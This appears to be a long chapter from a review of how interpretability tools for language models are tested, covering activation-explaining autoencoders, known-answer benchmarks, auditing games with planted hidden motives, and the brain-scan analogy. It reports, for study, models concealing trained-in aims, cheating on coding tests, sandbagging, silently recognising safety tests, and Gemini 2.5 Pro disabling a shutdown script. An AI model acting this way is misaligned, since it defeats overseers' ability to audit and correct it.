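Even a correct label describes only one feature, and someone still has to put many features together. In May 2026 a team at Anthropic introduced a method that describes all the activations at one token in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of the model they want to study:

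1. The original model reads a text, and the researchers record its activations at one token in one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives these activations in place of a word in a fixed prompt. It writes four or five short passages about them.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to reproduce the activations.
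4. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to a close reconstruction, and adjusts the reconstructor to get closer.

The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always guessing the average activations)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

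Without preparation, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They first trained both copies on these guesses, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser from drifting too far from the style of the guesses.

### Why good reconstruction does not guarantee true text

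The score doesn't measure whether the text is true. If the verbaliser always wrote "Wednesday" for Texas, and the reconstructor learned to turn "Wednesday" back into Texas, the score would not drop. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports private codes of this kind in all five standard training runs on small artificial texts whose true content was known. A separately trained reconstructor could still use the true claims, but could make little use of the false wording.

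The Claude autoencoders show little sign of such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the text, shuffled its parts and translated it into French, and the score fell only slightly. But the text can also contain false claims. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* describes two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B. One began with Claude's honest guesses and the other with guesses Claude had made false on purpose. A language model then compared the claims in their text with the source text.

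| | Began with honest guesses | Began with false guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained before the main training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after it | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before the main training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder became almost as good at reconstruction, although nearly everything it wrote was false. One likely reason is that even its false guesses usually quoted the last word of the source correctly. An autoencoder that described only the end of the text still reached 0.67.

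Šekrst and Geld describe the problem as the difference between identifying a state and explaining it. Suppose the text describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the list of words is enough to rebuild the activations, the claim about softening bad news can be false without lowering the score.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report many such errors. Given a couplet about a carrot, the verbaliser quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the input. For Claude Opus 4.6, roughly 64% of claims about the input's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about a named entity and 24% of claims about a specific detail. Accuracy did not improve with training, and the writing got worse. The researchers look for themes that recur at neighbouring tokens, because repeated claims were more often true.

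Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, studied four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims in the autoencoders' explanations. But a different language model, given only the explanations, could pick the source's real continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A person who reads the explanations literally will often be misled, even though they contain enough information for a good guess about the input.

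### Checking the readings by other means

All these error rates are for claims about the input, which anyone can check against the source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to test claims about the model's processing, such as that it "suspects a trick", because the source can't confirm them.

In the carrot couplet, the text suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 had already settled on "rabbit" as its rhyme before starting the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the results to Claude's activations. About half the time, Claude ended the line on "mouse" or "house".

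In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or other languages. The verbaliser's text repeatedly described the user as a Russian speaker, well before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme, because the text led the researchers to a cause they could confirm without the autoencoder.

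The researchers also looked for signs that Claude recognised safety tests without mentioning it. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if the text generated for any of those tokens referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses met this criterion, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never voiced suspicion. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the share was 26% for a popular coding benchmark and under 1% for ordinary conversations. The share generally fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic.

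Šekrst and Geld object that the same results would appear if the activations only reflected artificial wording or a benchmark's format. The objection seems right. The experiments show that something in the activations differs between tests and ordinary use, but they don't show that it is a belief.

### The auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the text helps an investigator. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that an earlier team had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive was to exploit supposed flaws in the reward model, the program that grades a model's answers during training, and it led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. The investigator, an AI agent that could question the model, had to find the motive behind these habits.

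Without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder mainly helped agents see what the habits had in common, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. The choice of layer also mattered, since reward models never appeared in the output of autoencoders trained on a later layer.

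This is a real improvement, but at least 85% of the runs still failed, and researchers had planted the motive. Results on naturally occurring behaviour are less encouraging. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. Natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders and models trained to answer questions about activations all failed to improve the agent's predictions. The verbaliser's text usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But for the changes that did affect behaviour, it described that part of the prompt as the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

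A person could learn from such text what the model was representing without learning why it acted as it did. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* tests whether the text reveals how a model solves a maths problem when the model writes out no steps, and concludes "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

The verbaliser's text may also give no information beyond what is already in the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) shows that on some tests of earlier methods, a model given only the input did as well. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, designed tests to avoid this problem. Qwen3-8B was usually better at naming a writer's native language or age group from the verbaliser's text than from the writer's own words, so the text made explicit some information that the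 model could not readily report.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding true claims directly. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the text more accurate, but doing it throughout training made the text vague and full of hedges. A verbaliser can avoid false statements by saying very little, so truth and usefulness need separate measurements here too.

### When an AI system is the reader

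In much of this work, AI systems already read the explanations. Language models label the features, check the verbaliser's claims and carry out the audit. People may have little choice but to rely on them, because a natural language autoencoder produces about 500 tokens for every token it analyses. A full account of a 10,000-token transcript would run to five million tokens.

People sometimes rely on reasoning they have not followed. Mathematicians accept computer-checked proofs that are too long to read, because the program that checks them can be small enough for people to understand. A natural language autoencoder has no such checker, since a good reconstruction does not show that the text is true. Dingeto also found that an adversary could remove about 87% of the reconstruction score's penalty for lying by editing the text to raise the score while keeping a lie in it.

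An AI reader may also share the faults of the model it examines. In the audit, the verbaliser started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbaliser may report honestly even when the original model would not, because its training rewards a full description of the activations. That is plausible, but a full description can still be false.

Human checks of AI readers are useful but limited. Two of the researchers graded 186 of the verbaliser's texts for references to a test and agreed with the automated grader 97% of the time. This shows that the grader interprets the texts much as people do, but not that the texts describe the activations correctly.

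It is better for the AI system to make a prediction that people can check. If it reports that Gemma misread a function because of the parameter names, a person can rename the parameters and count the errors before and after, without understanding any activations. The person still needs to understand the test and be sure that the AI system did not choose only tests it would pass. Checking a claim about a hidden motive is much harder, because people may not know which input would reveal the motive.

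## Tests with known answers and simple baselines

Researchers can't check a method's finding that a model has a hidden motive unless they know the model's real motive. They therefore also test their methods on systems they already understand, such as an old computer chip, a network compiled from a written program, or a model they have trained to misbehave. A method that finds the known answer should also beat simpler methods, since there is little point in analysing millions of activations to find something researchers could learn by asking the model.

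### A microprocessor as a test for neuroscience

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a test of this kind on their own field. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors, and built a simulator accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as an animal's behaviours, and recorded every transistor while each game started up.

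Engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as registers that hold numbers and a unit that adds them. These parts are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the usual methods of neuroscience would lead toward this description.

They began by disabling one transistor at a time, as neuroscientists study animals with damage to one part of the brain. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game, because each of those transistors helps with a simple operation, such as addition, that only that game needed while it was starting. A researcher who didn't know this might have wrongly called one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

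Neuroscientists also describe a neuron by what it responds to. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct connection with brightness. Average activity in different areas of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for detecting influence between areas identified some connections correctly and missed others. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Knowing that these signals exist does not explain how the chip computes anything.

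Jonas and Kording conclude that more data would not have helped, because they already had all of it, and that neuroscientists should try their methods on systems like this chip before trusting them on brains. They concede that a brain is not a processor and that starting up a whole game is a poor experiment. They say disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single calculation. Someone who already suspected that the chip contained an adder might have found it.

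Interpretability researchers can meet some of these conditions because they can study tasks as narrow as choosing between Mary and John, but their methods closely resemble the ones that failed. Disabling a transistor is ablation, describing it by the pixels it responds to is much like labelling a neuron by the sentences that activate it most, and matching patterns to known signals is a kind of probing.

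### Networks built from a known program

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. Miller and colleagues' network for counting the letter x was compiled this way, so they knew its correct circuit. Writing enough programs for a good test takes a long time, so Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, tried to have GPT-4-turbo write them. It got only 57 of 101 right, and people wrote the others. The finished collection has 121 programs.

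Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them might fail on trained networks. As a compromise, *InterpBench* (2024) provides 85 networks that went through ordinary training with the extra requirement that changing one of their parts had to have the same effect as changing the matching part of a compiled network. They also have spare attention heads that play no part in the program, which a method could include by mistake. One more network carries out a simplified version of the circuit for the Mary and John task.

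Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained a similar network for that task and tested methods on it alongside four ordinary language models. Nobody knows the true circuits in the ordinary models, so there the researchers measured faithfulness. A method could look good simply because it chose a large circuit, so they scored each method over a range of circuit sizes:

distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*

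Here *C*ₖ is the circuit that the method selects using a proportion *k* of the network's connections, and *f* is the share of the behaviour that this circuit recovers. A method whose circuits recovered 90% of the behaviour at every size would score 0.1, and a perfect method would score 0. For the network with the known circuit, accuracy could be measured directly, as the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above one from outside it. Guessing gives about 0.5.

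| Method for ranking connections | Accuracy on the known circuit (higher is better) | Distance on GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Fast approximation to patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| The same, with average activations as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Slower, more careful approximation | 0.81 | 0.03 |

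Patching each connection separately gave the most faithful circuits for GPT-2 small, but did worse than guessing on the network with a known answer. Mueller and colleagues suggest this happened because patching is so slow that they used fewer examples, and because it measures connections one at a time, although they may matter only in combination. These results come from different networks, so they do not prove that faithfulness is misleading. But someone relying only on the GPT-2 scores could have chosen a method that failed on the network with a known answer.

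The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model stores intermediate values. To add 17 and 25, a person adds 7 and 5 and carries a 1, whereas 30 + 47 has nothing to carry. If a method has found where the model stores the carried digit, copying that part of the activations from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The table gives the percentage of such swaps that had the predicted effect, averaged over layers. The multiple-choice tests used school science questions, and the value to find was the position of the right answer.

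| Intermediate value and model | Trained directions | Plain neurons | Sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, Gemma-2 2B | 76 | 63 | 54 |
| Position of the answer, Llama-3.1 8B | 74 | 69 | 55 |
| Carried digit, Gemma-2 2B | 31 | 33 | 32 |
| Carried digit, Llama-3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 38 |

The trained directions come from distributed alignment search. Their lead is less impressive than it looks, because the method trains them to maximise the same score that the benchmark uses, and Makelov and colleagues showed that such directions can work through dormant pathways. Neither problem explains why the sparse autoencoder features did no better than the neurons they were supposed to improve on, since the researchers selected both in the same way.

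Entrants in a later competition based on the benchmark improved the scores, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). Circuit methods did better when entrants combined several of them or dropped components whose effects were unstable. The large gains for intermediate values came from non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues had used such maps to match networks with random weights to an algorithm, so one would want to see the winning entries fail on a random network before counting these gains as progress.

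### When the model gives the answer away

A test with a known answer can still overstate how useful an interpretability tool is. An investigator who can both use the tool and chat with the model may learn the model's secret rule from the chat rather than from the tool.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to separate these cases. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to give yes-or-no answers according to hidden rules. For example, a model might be given ten facts about a car and decide whether to buy it, using a rule that depended on only one to four of those facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on irrelevant facts, and a third learned no explanation. An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and proposed a rule. Another model used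 the proposed rule to predict 90 more decisions.

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they gave false explanations or none, gradient-based tools worked best, raising accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools estimate how much the answer would change if one of the facts changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into words by applying the model's final step early, gave no reliable benefit.

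Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × *I*)

*I* is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's next answer, for someone who already has the ten decisions, the model's explanation and the new input. If *I* is 0.02 nats (the natural-logarithm version of bits), even a perfect user gains at most 10 percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the rule, both *I* and the gain are close to zero.

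Their analysis suggests that most of the tools failed because their outputs mainly reflected which fact the model was reading and its value, and showed little about whether the fact affected the decision. A model can represent a car's colour very clearly without using it in the decision. Merin found much the same with probes for unwritten countries. An automated search through 78 further experiments produced only small improvements on the gradient methods.

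### Auditing games

Hidden aims are harder to find than rules about cars, because the investigator does not know what kind of thing to look for. In March 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported a game in which four teams of people investigated the model whose hidden aim led it to put chocolate in recipes. The teams were not told the aim. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and each found the aim within 90 minutes. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing the aim. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the aim.

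This is weaker evidence for interpretability than it first appears, because the winning teams had the training data as well as the internals. A small part of that data was the documents that had planted the aim, and some solutions amounted to a clever search for suspicious documents. An auditor of an ordinary model might have no such documents to find. Four teams is also a small sample, and people cannot play again once they know the answer. Researchers have since replaced the teams with AI agents, and Anthropic tested natural language autoencoders on the same model this way.

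*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models with conversations that demonstrated it, and in others with invented documents that described it. These models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them to conceal it. They trained some using only examples of good concealment, and for others they also penalised disclosure.

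The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts at each model with each tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

| Extra tool | What the tool uses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | Behaviour | 58.0% |
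| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | Behaviour | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the answer, with many generated prompts | Behaviour | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | Behaviour | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations toward honesty | Internals | 22.3% |

The three leading tools did well largely because a helper model wrote many varied prompts for them. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than plain conversation. The agent never tried plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available. A ranking like this therefore partly measures how much work went into making each tool easy to use, although the internal tools had also gone through several rounds of filtering and improvement.

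Internal tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had seen only examples of concealment. On models that had also been penalised for confessing, the tools made the agent slightly worse. The most useful tools were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and steering toward confession. Steering also did harm, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent wasted time on these.

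Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, with one exception. On a model that was hostile to AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. But activation oracles led to 14 successes on the same model, and two of the behavioural tools led to 15.

Good evidence did not always lead to a correct answer. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only recognised the test cases. An autoencoder found features for the format of these problems, but the auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same problem with behavioural evidence, so it is not specific to interpretability. A tool can therefore look excellent when tested alone and still not help an audit.

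However, behavioural tools don't always do better. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game in which investigators could not tell from behaviour alone which models were deliberately doing badly on tests of ability.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

By early 2025, after several years of work on sparse autoencoders, several groups were asking whether simpler methods would do the same jobs. Kantamneni and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks. They chose conditions in which named features ought to help, such as very few training examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. Autoencoders sometimes did better on individual tasks, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

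The AxBench benchmark, also from early 2025, tested steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it writes about a chosen concept. Asking the model in the prompt to write about the concept worked best, and fine-tuning came second. For detecting a concept, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

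Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion about its own work. When it tried to detect harmful requests, a plain probe performed better on new kinds of data than a classifier built from a few understandable features. The team had expected the classifier to be more robust because it would be less able to rely on chance patterns in the training data. Attempts to use autoencoders to remove knowledge from a model also went badly, and in March 2025 the team announced that it was giving this research lower priority.

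Later work has qualified these results somewhat. Arad and colleagues showed in 2025 that steering had worked poorly partly because of the choice of features. Many features respond to a concept in the input without influencing the output. Discarding these made steering two to three times as effective, close to the methods that learn from labelled examples. Nguyen and colleagues found that autoencoder features detected personal information better than plain probes did, except when all the text was in English.

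Defenders of autoencoders argue more generally that these comparisons use the wrong task. A researcher who trains a probe for harmful requests already knows what to look for and has labelled examples. An autoencoder requires neither, so it is naturally suited to finding things that nobody thought to look for. DeepMind's team accepts this, and cites features that distinguish people and places a model can recall facts about from those it cannot. The argument is less convincing because autoencoders seldom helped with the audits in *AuditBench*, which are open-ended searches.

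### Proxy tasks

DeepMind's team also concluded that it had measured progress badly. For much of 2024, it judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations from a given number of features. New designs kept improving this score. A perfect score would have been very valuable, but nobody expected one, and nobody could say what a smaller error would let people do.

The team now recommends proxy tasks, which have objective results and stand in for goals that researchers cannot test directly, such as catching a future model that is scheming against its developers. Examples include finding a planted aim and extracting dangerous knowledge from a model that has learned to refuse requests for it. The team considers a proxy task good if success would make someone believe that the larger goal was closer. Better reconstruction fails this test, and the team says it learned far more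 from a few months of practical tasks. It has since given up full reverse-engineering of networks as its main aim.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero, apparently because the model recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, bad behaviour reappeared in about 8% of cases. They could then compare ways of suppressing the recognition by how much bad behaviour reappeared. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than a simple direction computed from contrasting examples.

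Simple methods sometimes make it unnecessary to examine a model's internals. DeepMind researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read the reasoning the model wrote before acting, in which it seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they told it explicitly that the shutdown came first, it always complied. Analysing its activations could hardly have given a more useful answer and would have taken much more work.

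A proxy task can also mislead. A lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark because the models in it write "I should lie now" before lying, but miss every model that lies without writing this. Similarly, a method that finds planted faults may not find real ones.

### Are planted faults too easy to find?

Researchers usually plant a fault by training a finished model for a short time on a narrow set of examples. Minder and colleagues found that this leaves an obvious trace. They ran unrelated text through a model before and after such training and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference often revealed the subject of the training, even on the first few words of the text. A fault that arose gradually during the model's original training, among trillions of words on other subjects, might leave no such trace.

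Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They gave small models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They planted each quirk by seven methods, producing 61 models, and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. They then trained 96 more models, which learned the quirks only by imitating the first models' answers.

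The quirks were equally visible in the models' behaviour but not equally easy to find in their internals. Activation oracles identified them in 41.1% of cases in the first group and 16.3% in the imitators. The rate was only 10.8% when the researchers had built the quirk into a stage of the model's original training, the closest of their methods to how a fault might arise naturally. No simple rule predicted the other results well. Mixing unrelated data into the training should make a quirk harder to find, but it did so in only two of eight comparisons, made the quirk easier to find in two, and made little difference in four. Changing the base model sometimes changed which planting method made quirks easiest to find.

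The best results also depended on having a copy of the model from before it had the quirk. This is a serious limitation for audits, because when a fault comes from ordinary training, every version similar enough for a fair comparison may have it too. Szablewski and colleagues used models with only about a billion weights, so the exact figures may not hold for large ones. But their results are strong evidence that finding one planted fault isn't enough to show that a tool works.

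One reply is that an easy test is still useful if methods fail it. Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that cannot recover a rule about four facts are unlikely to uncover a complicated hidden aim. On this view, a method's failure to find a planted fault is more informative than its success.

That reasoning assumes that planting a fault only ever makes it easier to find, but *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) gives evidence that planting can make it harder. Careless training can damage a model, so that it repeats itself or can no longer hold a conversation. The researchers examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that conversation scores had fallen to about 86% of the original model's, and that the models' written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's. When the researchers planted the same rules by a gentler method, much of the damage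 disappeared. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most.

They found a similar pattern in 19 of the models with harmless quirks. The more general knowledge a model had kept, the more clearly the logit lens showed its quirk, with a correlation of 0.76. Some of the poor results for internal tools may therefore come from damaged test models. This evidence mainly concerns the logit lens, and a correlation across 19 models cannot show that the damage caused the poor results. Still, it weakens the argument that failing an easy test is conclusive evidence against a tool.

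Wang, Bau and Wallace conclude that researchers should check a test model for more than the planted behaviour. It should show the fault only when the trigger is present, keep its general abilities, and otherwise write and process text much as the original did. One way to get closer to this is to average the weights from before and after the training:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights

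The fault and any damage are both at full strength when *q* is 1 and absent when *q* is 0. Researchers can look for a value in between that keeps most of the fault and little of the damage. Wang, Bau and Wallace also planted more realistic faults. One was a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis because a patient is a woman, which a medical model could plausibly learn from its training data.

Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which way best imitates a real fault. This is sensible, and would have shown that several tools worked only on models trained on documents. But it cannot show that any of these training methods imitates a real fault closely enough. Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones, and in their own experiments on natural behaviour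 the internal tools gave no improvement.

Researchers occasionally know the cause of a natural fault, as with the faulty training examples that led Claude to reply in Russian. More cases like this would make a better test than any planted quirk. But researchers know these causes only because some method found them, so a collection of such cases would leave out the faults that every method missed.

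## The comparison with medical imaging

Researchers often compare the tool they hope to build for examining neural networks to a medical scan. When a radiologist sees a possible tumour on a scan, a surgeon can remove it and a pathologist can examine the tissue. Researchers can seldom check a suspected fault in a neural network so directly.

In 2025, Amodei compared interpretability to medical imaging. Anthropic's long-run aim was to give advanced models a "brain scan", a checkup with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, such as tendencies to lie or seek power and flaws that let users bypass a model's restrictions. It would also identify the model's general strengths and weaknesses. Developers would use the scan alongside training, much as a doctor might order an MRI (magnetic resonance imaging) scan, prescribe a drug, and order another MRI to see whether the drug was working.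 Amodei said he would "bet strongly" on a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, and Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. But he thought it was too early for governments to mandate such scans, because it was unclear what a law should require companies to do.

### A literal version

Jeong (2026) takes the comparison almost literally in *Model Medicine*. Jeong, who has a medical degree, built Neural MRI, open-source software that groups existing interpretability methods under the names of five types of brain scan.

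| Type of scan | What it shows in a patient | What Neural MRI shows under the same name |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Anatomy, through the contrast between tissues | The number and arrangement of layers and attention heads |
| T2 | Fluid and swelling | Statistics of the weights, such as layers whose weights barely vary |
| Functional MRI | Blood oxygen, as a sign of active regions | Which components are most active on a prompt |
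| DTI | The movement of water along nerve fibres | Which activations change the answer when the software corrupts them |
| FLAIR | Damage that the signal from fluid would otherwise hide | Irregularities, such as successive layers with nearly identical outputs |

The network scans resemble medical scans more in name than in what they measure. Medical scans measure different physical properties of the same tissue, so each can reveal something the others miss. The network version of a T1 scan lists layers and attention heads, which the developers chose and could look up.

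Jeong tried the software on three small open models, mostly with the prompt "The capital of France is". It rated Gemma-2-2B healthy, although its most likely next word was "a", not "Paris". Jeong disabled or amplified ten of the model's components in 30 tests, and the top word never changed. After instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, Gemma output "Paris", but 8 of 24 such tests changed its answer. The same kind of training made Llama slightly more robust, reducing its failures from 4 to 2, and left Qwen with 3.

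Jeong concludes that a scan of the original model can predict how it will respond to tuning. The evidence is weak, because Jeong used only one prompt and derived the rule from the same three pairs of models that it explains. Jeong is more cautious about diagnosis, and writes that Neural MRI cannot diagnose a model, just as a brain MRI cannot diagnose depression.

### What doctors rely on when they read a scan

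Doctors can trust an ordinary scan of the body's structure because they know the physics behind the image, patients resemble one another, and findings can be checked against tissue. Each of these conditions holds only partly for neural networks.

An MRI scanner's magnet lines up hydrogen nuclei, most of them in water and fat. A radio pulse disturbs the nuclei, and they recover at a rate that depends on the tissue around them. Because of this physics, a doctor knows that the tissue in a bright patch is different, but the physics alone doesn't identify the disease that caused it. Software records a neural network's activations exactly, so researchers don't need physics to read them, but they lack a well-tested theory of what a pattern of activations does in the computation.

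A radiologist also knows where the liver should be and what a healthy one looks like. But people's anatomy is similar only up to a point. Devlin and Poldrack (2007) describe research which found that, in many regions of the brain, the borders visible on the surface were poor predictors of the borders between tissue types seen under a microscope.

Neural networks have much less anatomy in common than human bodies do. Jeong found that Gemma spread its activity across all its layers, while Llama concentrated it in the first two MLP steps, so each looks abnormal when judged against the other. Jeong calls this "baseline bias" and recommends comparing a model with itself, for example before and after further training. Networks may have more in common in the algorithms they use. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes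 while the components that carried it out changed.

The check against tissue is the hardest to replace. Medical researchers call an independent source of truth a reference standard, and for a tumour it is usually a pathologist's examination of tissue. Interpretability researchers have a reference standard for faults they planted themselves, but rarely for natural ones. For some faults, it is hard to imagine what the standard would be. A tendency to deceive is more like depression than a tumour. Psychiatrists diagnose depression by interviewing and observing the patient, but an interview is an unreliable way to find out whether a model is deceptive.

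In other respects a network is a much better subject than a patient, because researchers can record, repeat and alter its computation at will. A typical scan of brain activity divides the brain into about 60,000 small blocks, each containing a vast number of neurons, and measures each block every two or three seconds. Researchers also can't make a person repeat exactly the same thoughts for a second scan.

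### Functional imaging as a closer comparison

A structural scan can show a tumour because a tumour is a lump of tissue, but the faults on Amodei's list would not show up in a diagram of a model's layers. Researchers look for them in the activations while the model is running, and infer what the model is doing from the patterns they find.

This is closer to functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of nerve activity. Researchers typically compare the signal during a task with the signal at rest and interpret the difference. This comparison is less flattering than the one Amodei chose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts a series of failures in fMRI research and the criticism that the method has had little relevance to clinical practice. It argues that interpretability now has similar problems.

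The best-known failure is described in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009). The researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotions the people were feeling. They alternated ten-second blocks of photographs with twelve seconds of rest, then tested each voxel (a small block of the image) for a difference between the two conditions. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the threshold of *p* < 0.001, and several of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain.

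Each test had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false positive, so noise alone should produce about eight. If the voxels were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁸⁰⁶⁴ ≈ 99.97%

Neighbouring voxels are correlated, partly because researchers blur the image before analysing it, so false positives tend to form clumps that look like real regions. Bennett and colleagues then applied two standard corrections for the number of tests. Neither left any significant voxels, even with five times the usual tolerance for false positives.

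All the major software packages already included such corrections, but many researchers did not use them. In the later journal version, Bennett and colleagues counted fMRI studies published in five journals in 2008. In total, 347 of the 490 studies (71%) made a correction. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 researchers had made one. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found that uncorrected results had since become much rarer.

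Suppose a researcher tests each of the 30 million features in a dictionary for a link with dishonest answers, using the same threshold. About 30,000 features would pass even if none were linked to dishonesty. Activations contain no scanner noise, but the researcher can test only a sample of answers, and some features will differ between the honest and dishonest ones by chance. Correcting for the number of tests deals with these chance differences, but not with patterns that even a network with random weights produces consistently.

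### Testing the corrections themselves

A correction helps only if its real error rate matches its stated rate. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested this with scans of healthy people at rest. They ran 3 million group analyses on random selections of these people, treating them as if they had been doing a task. There was no task, so every significant result was a false positive. With the usual settings, 5% of the analyses should have produced a false positive.

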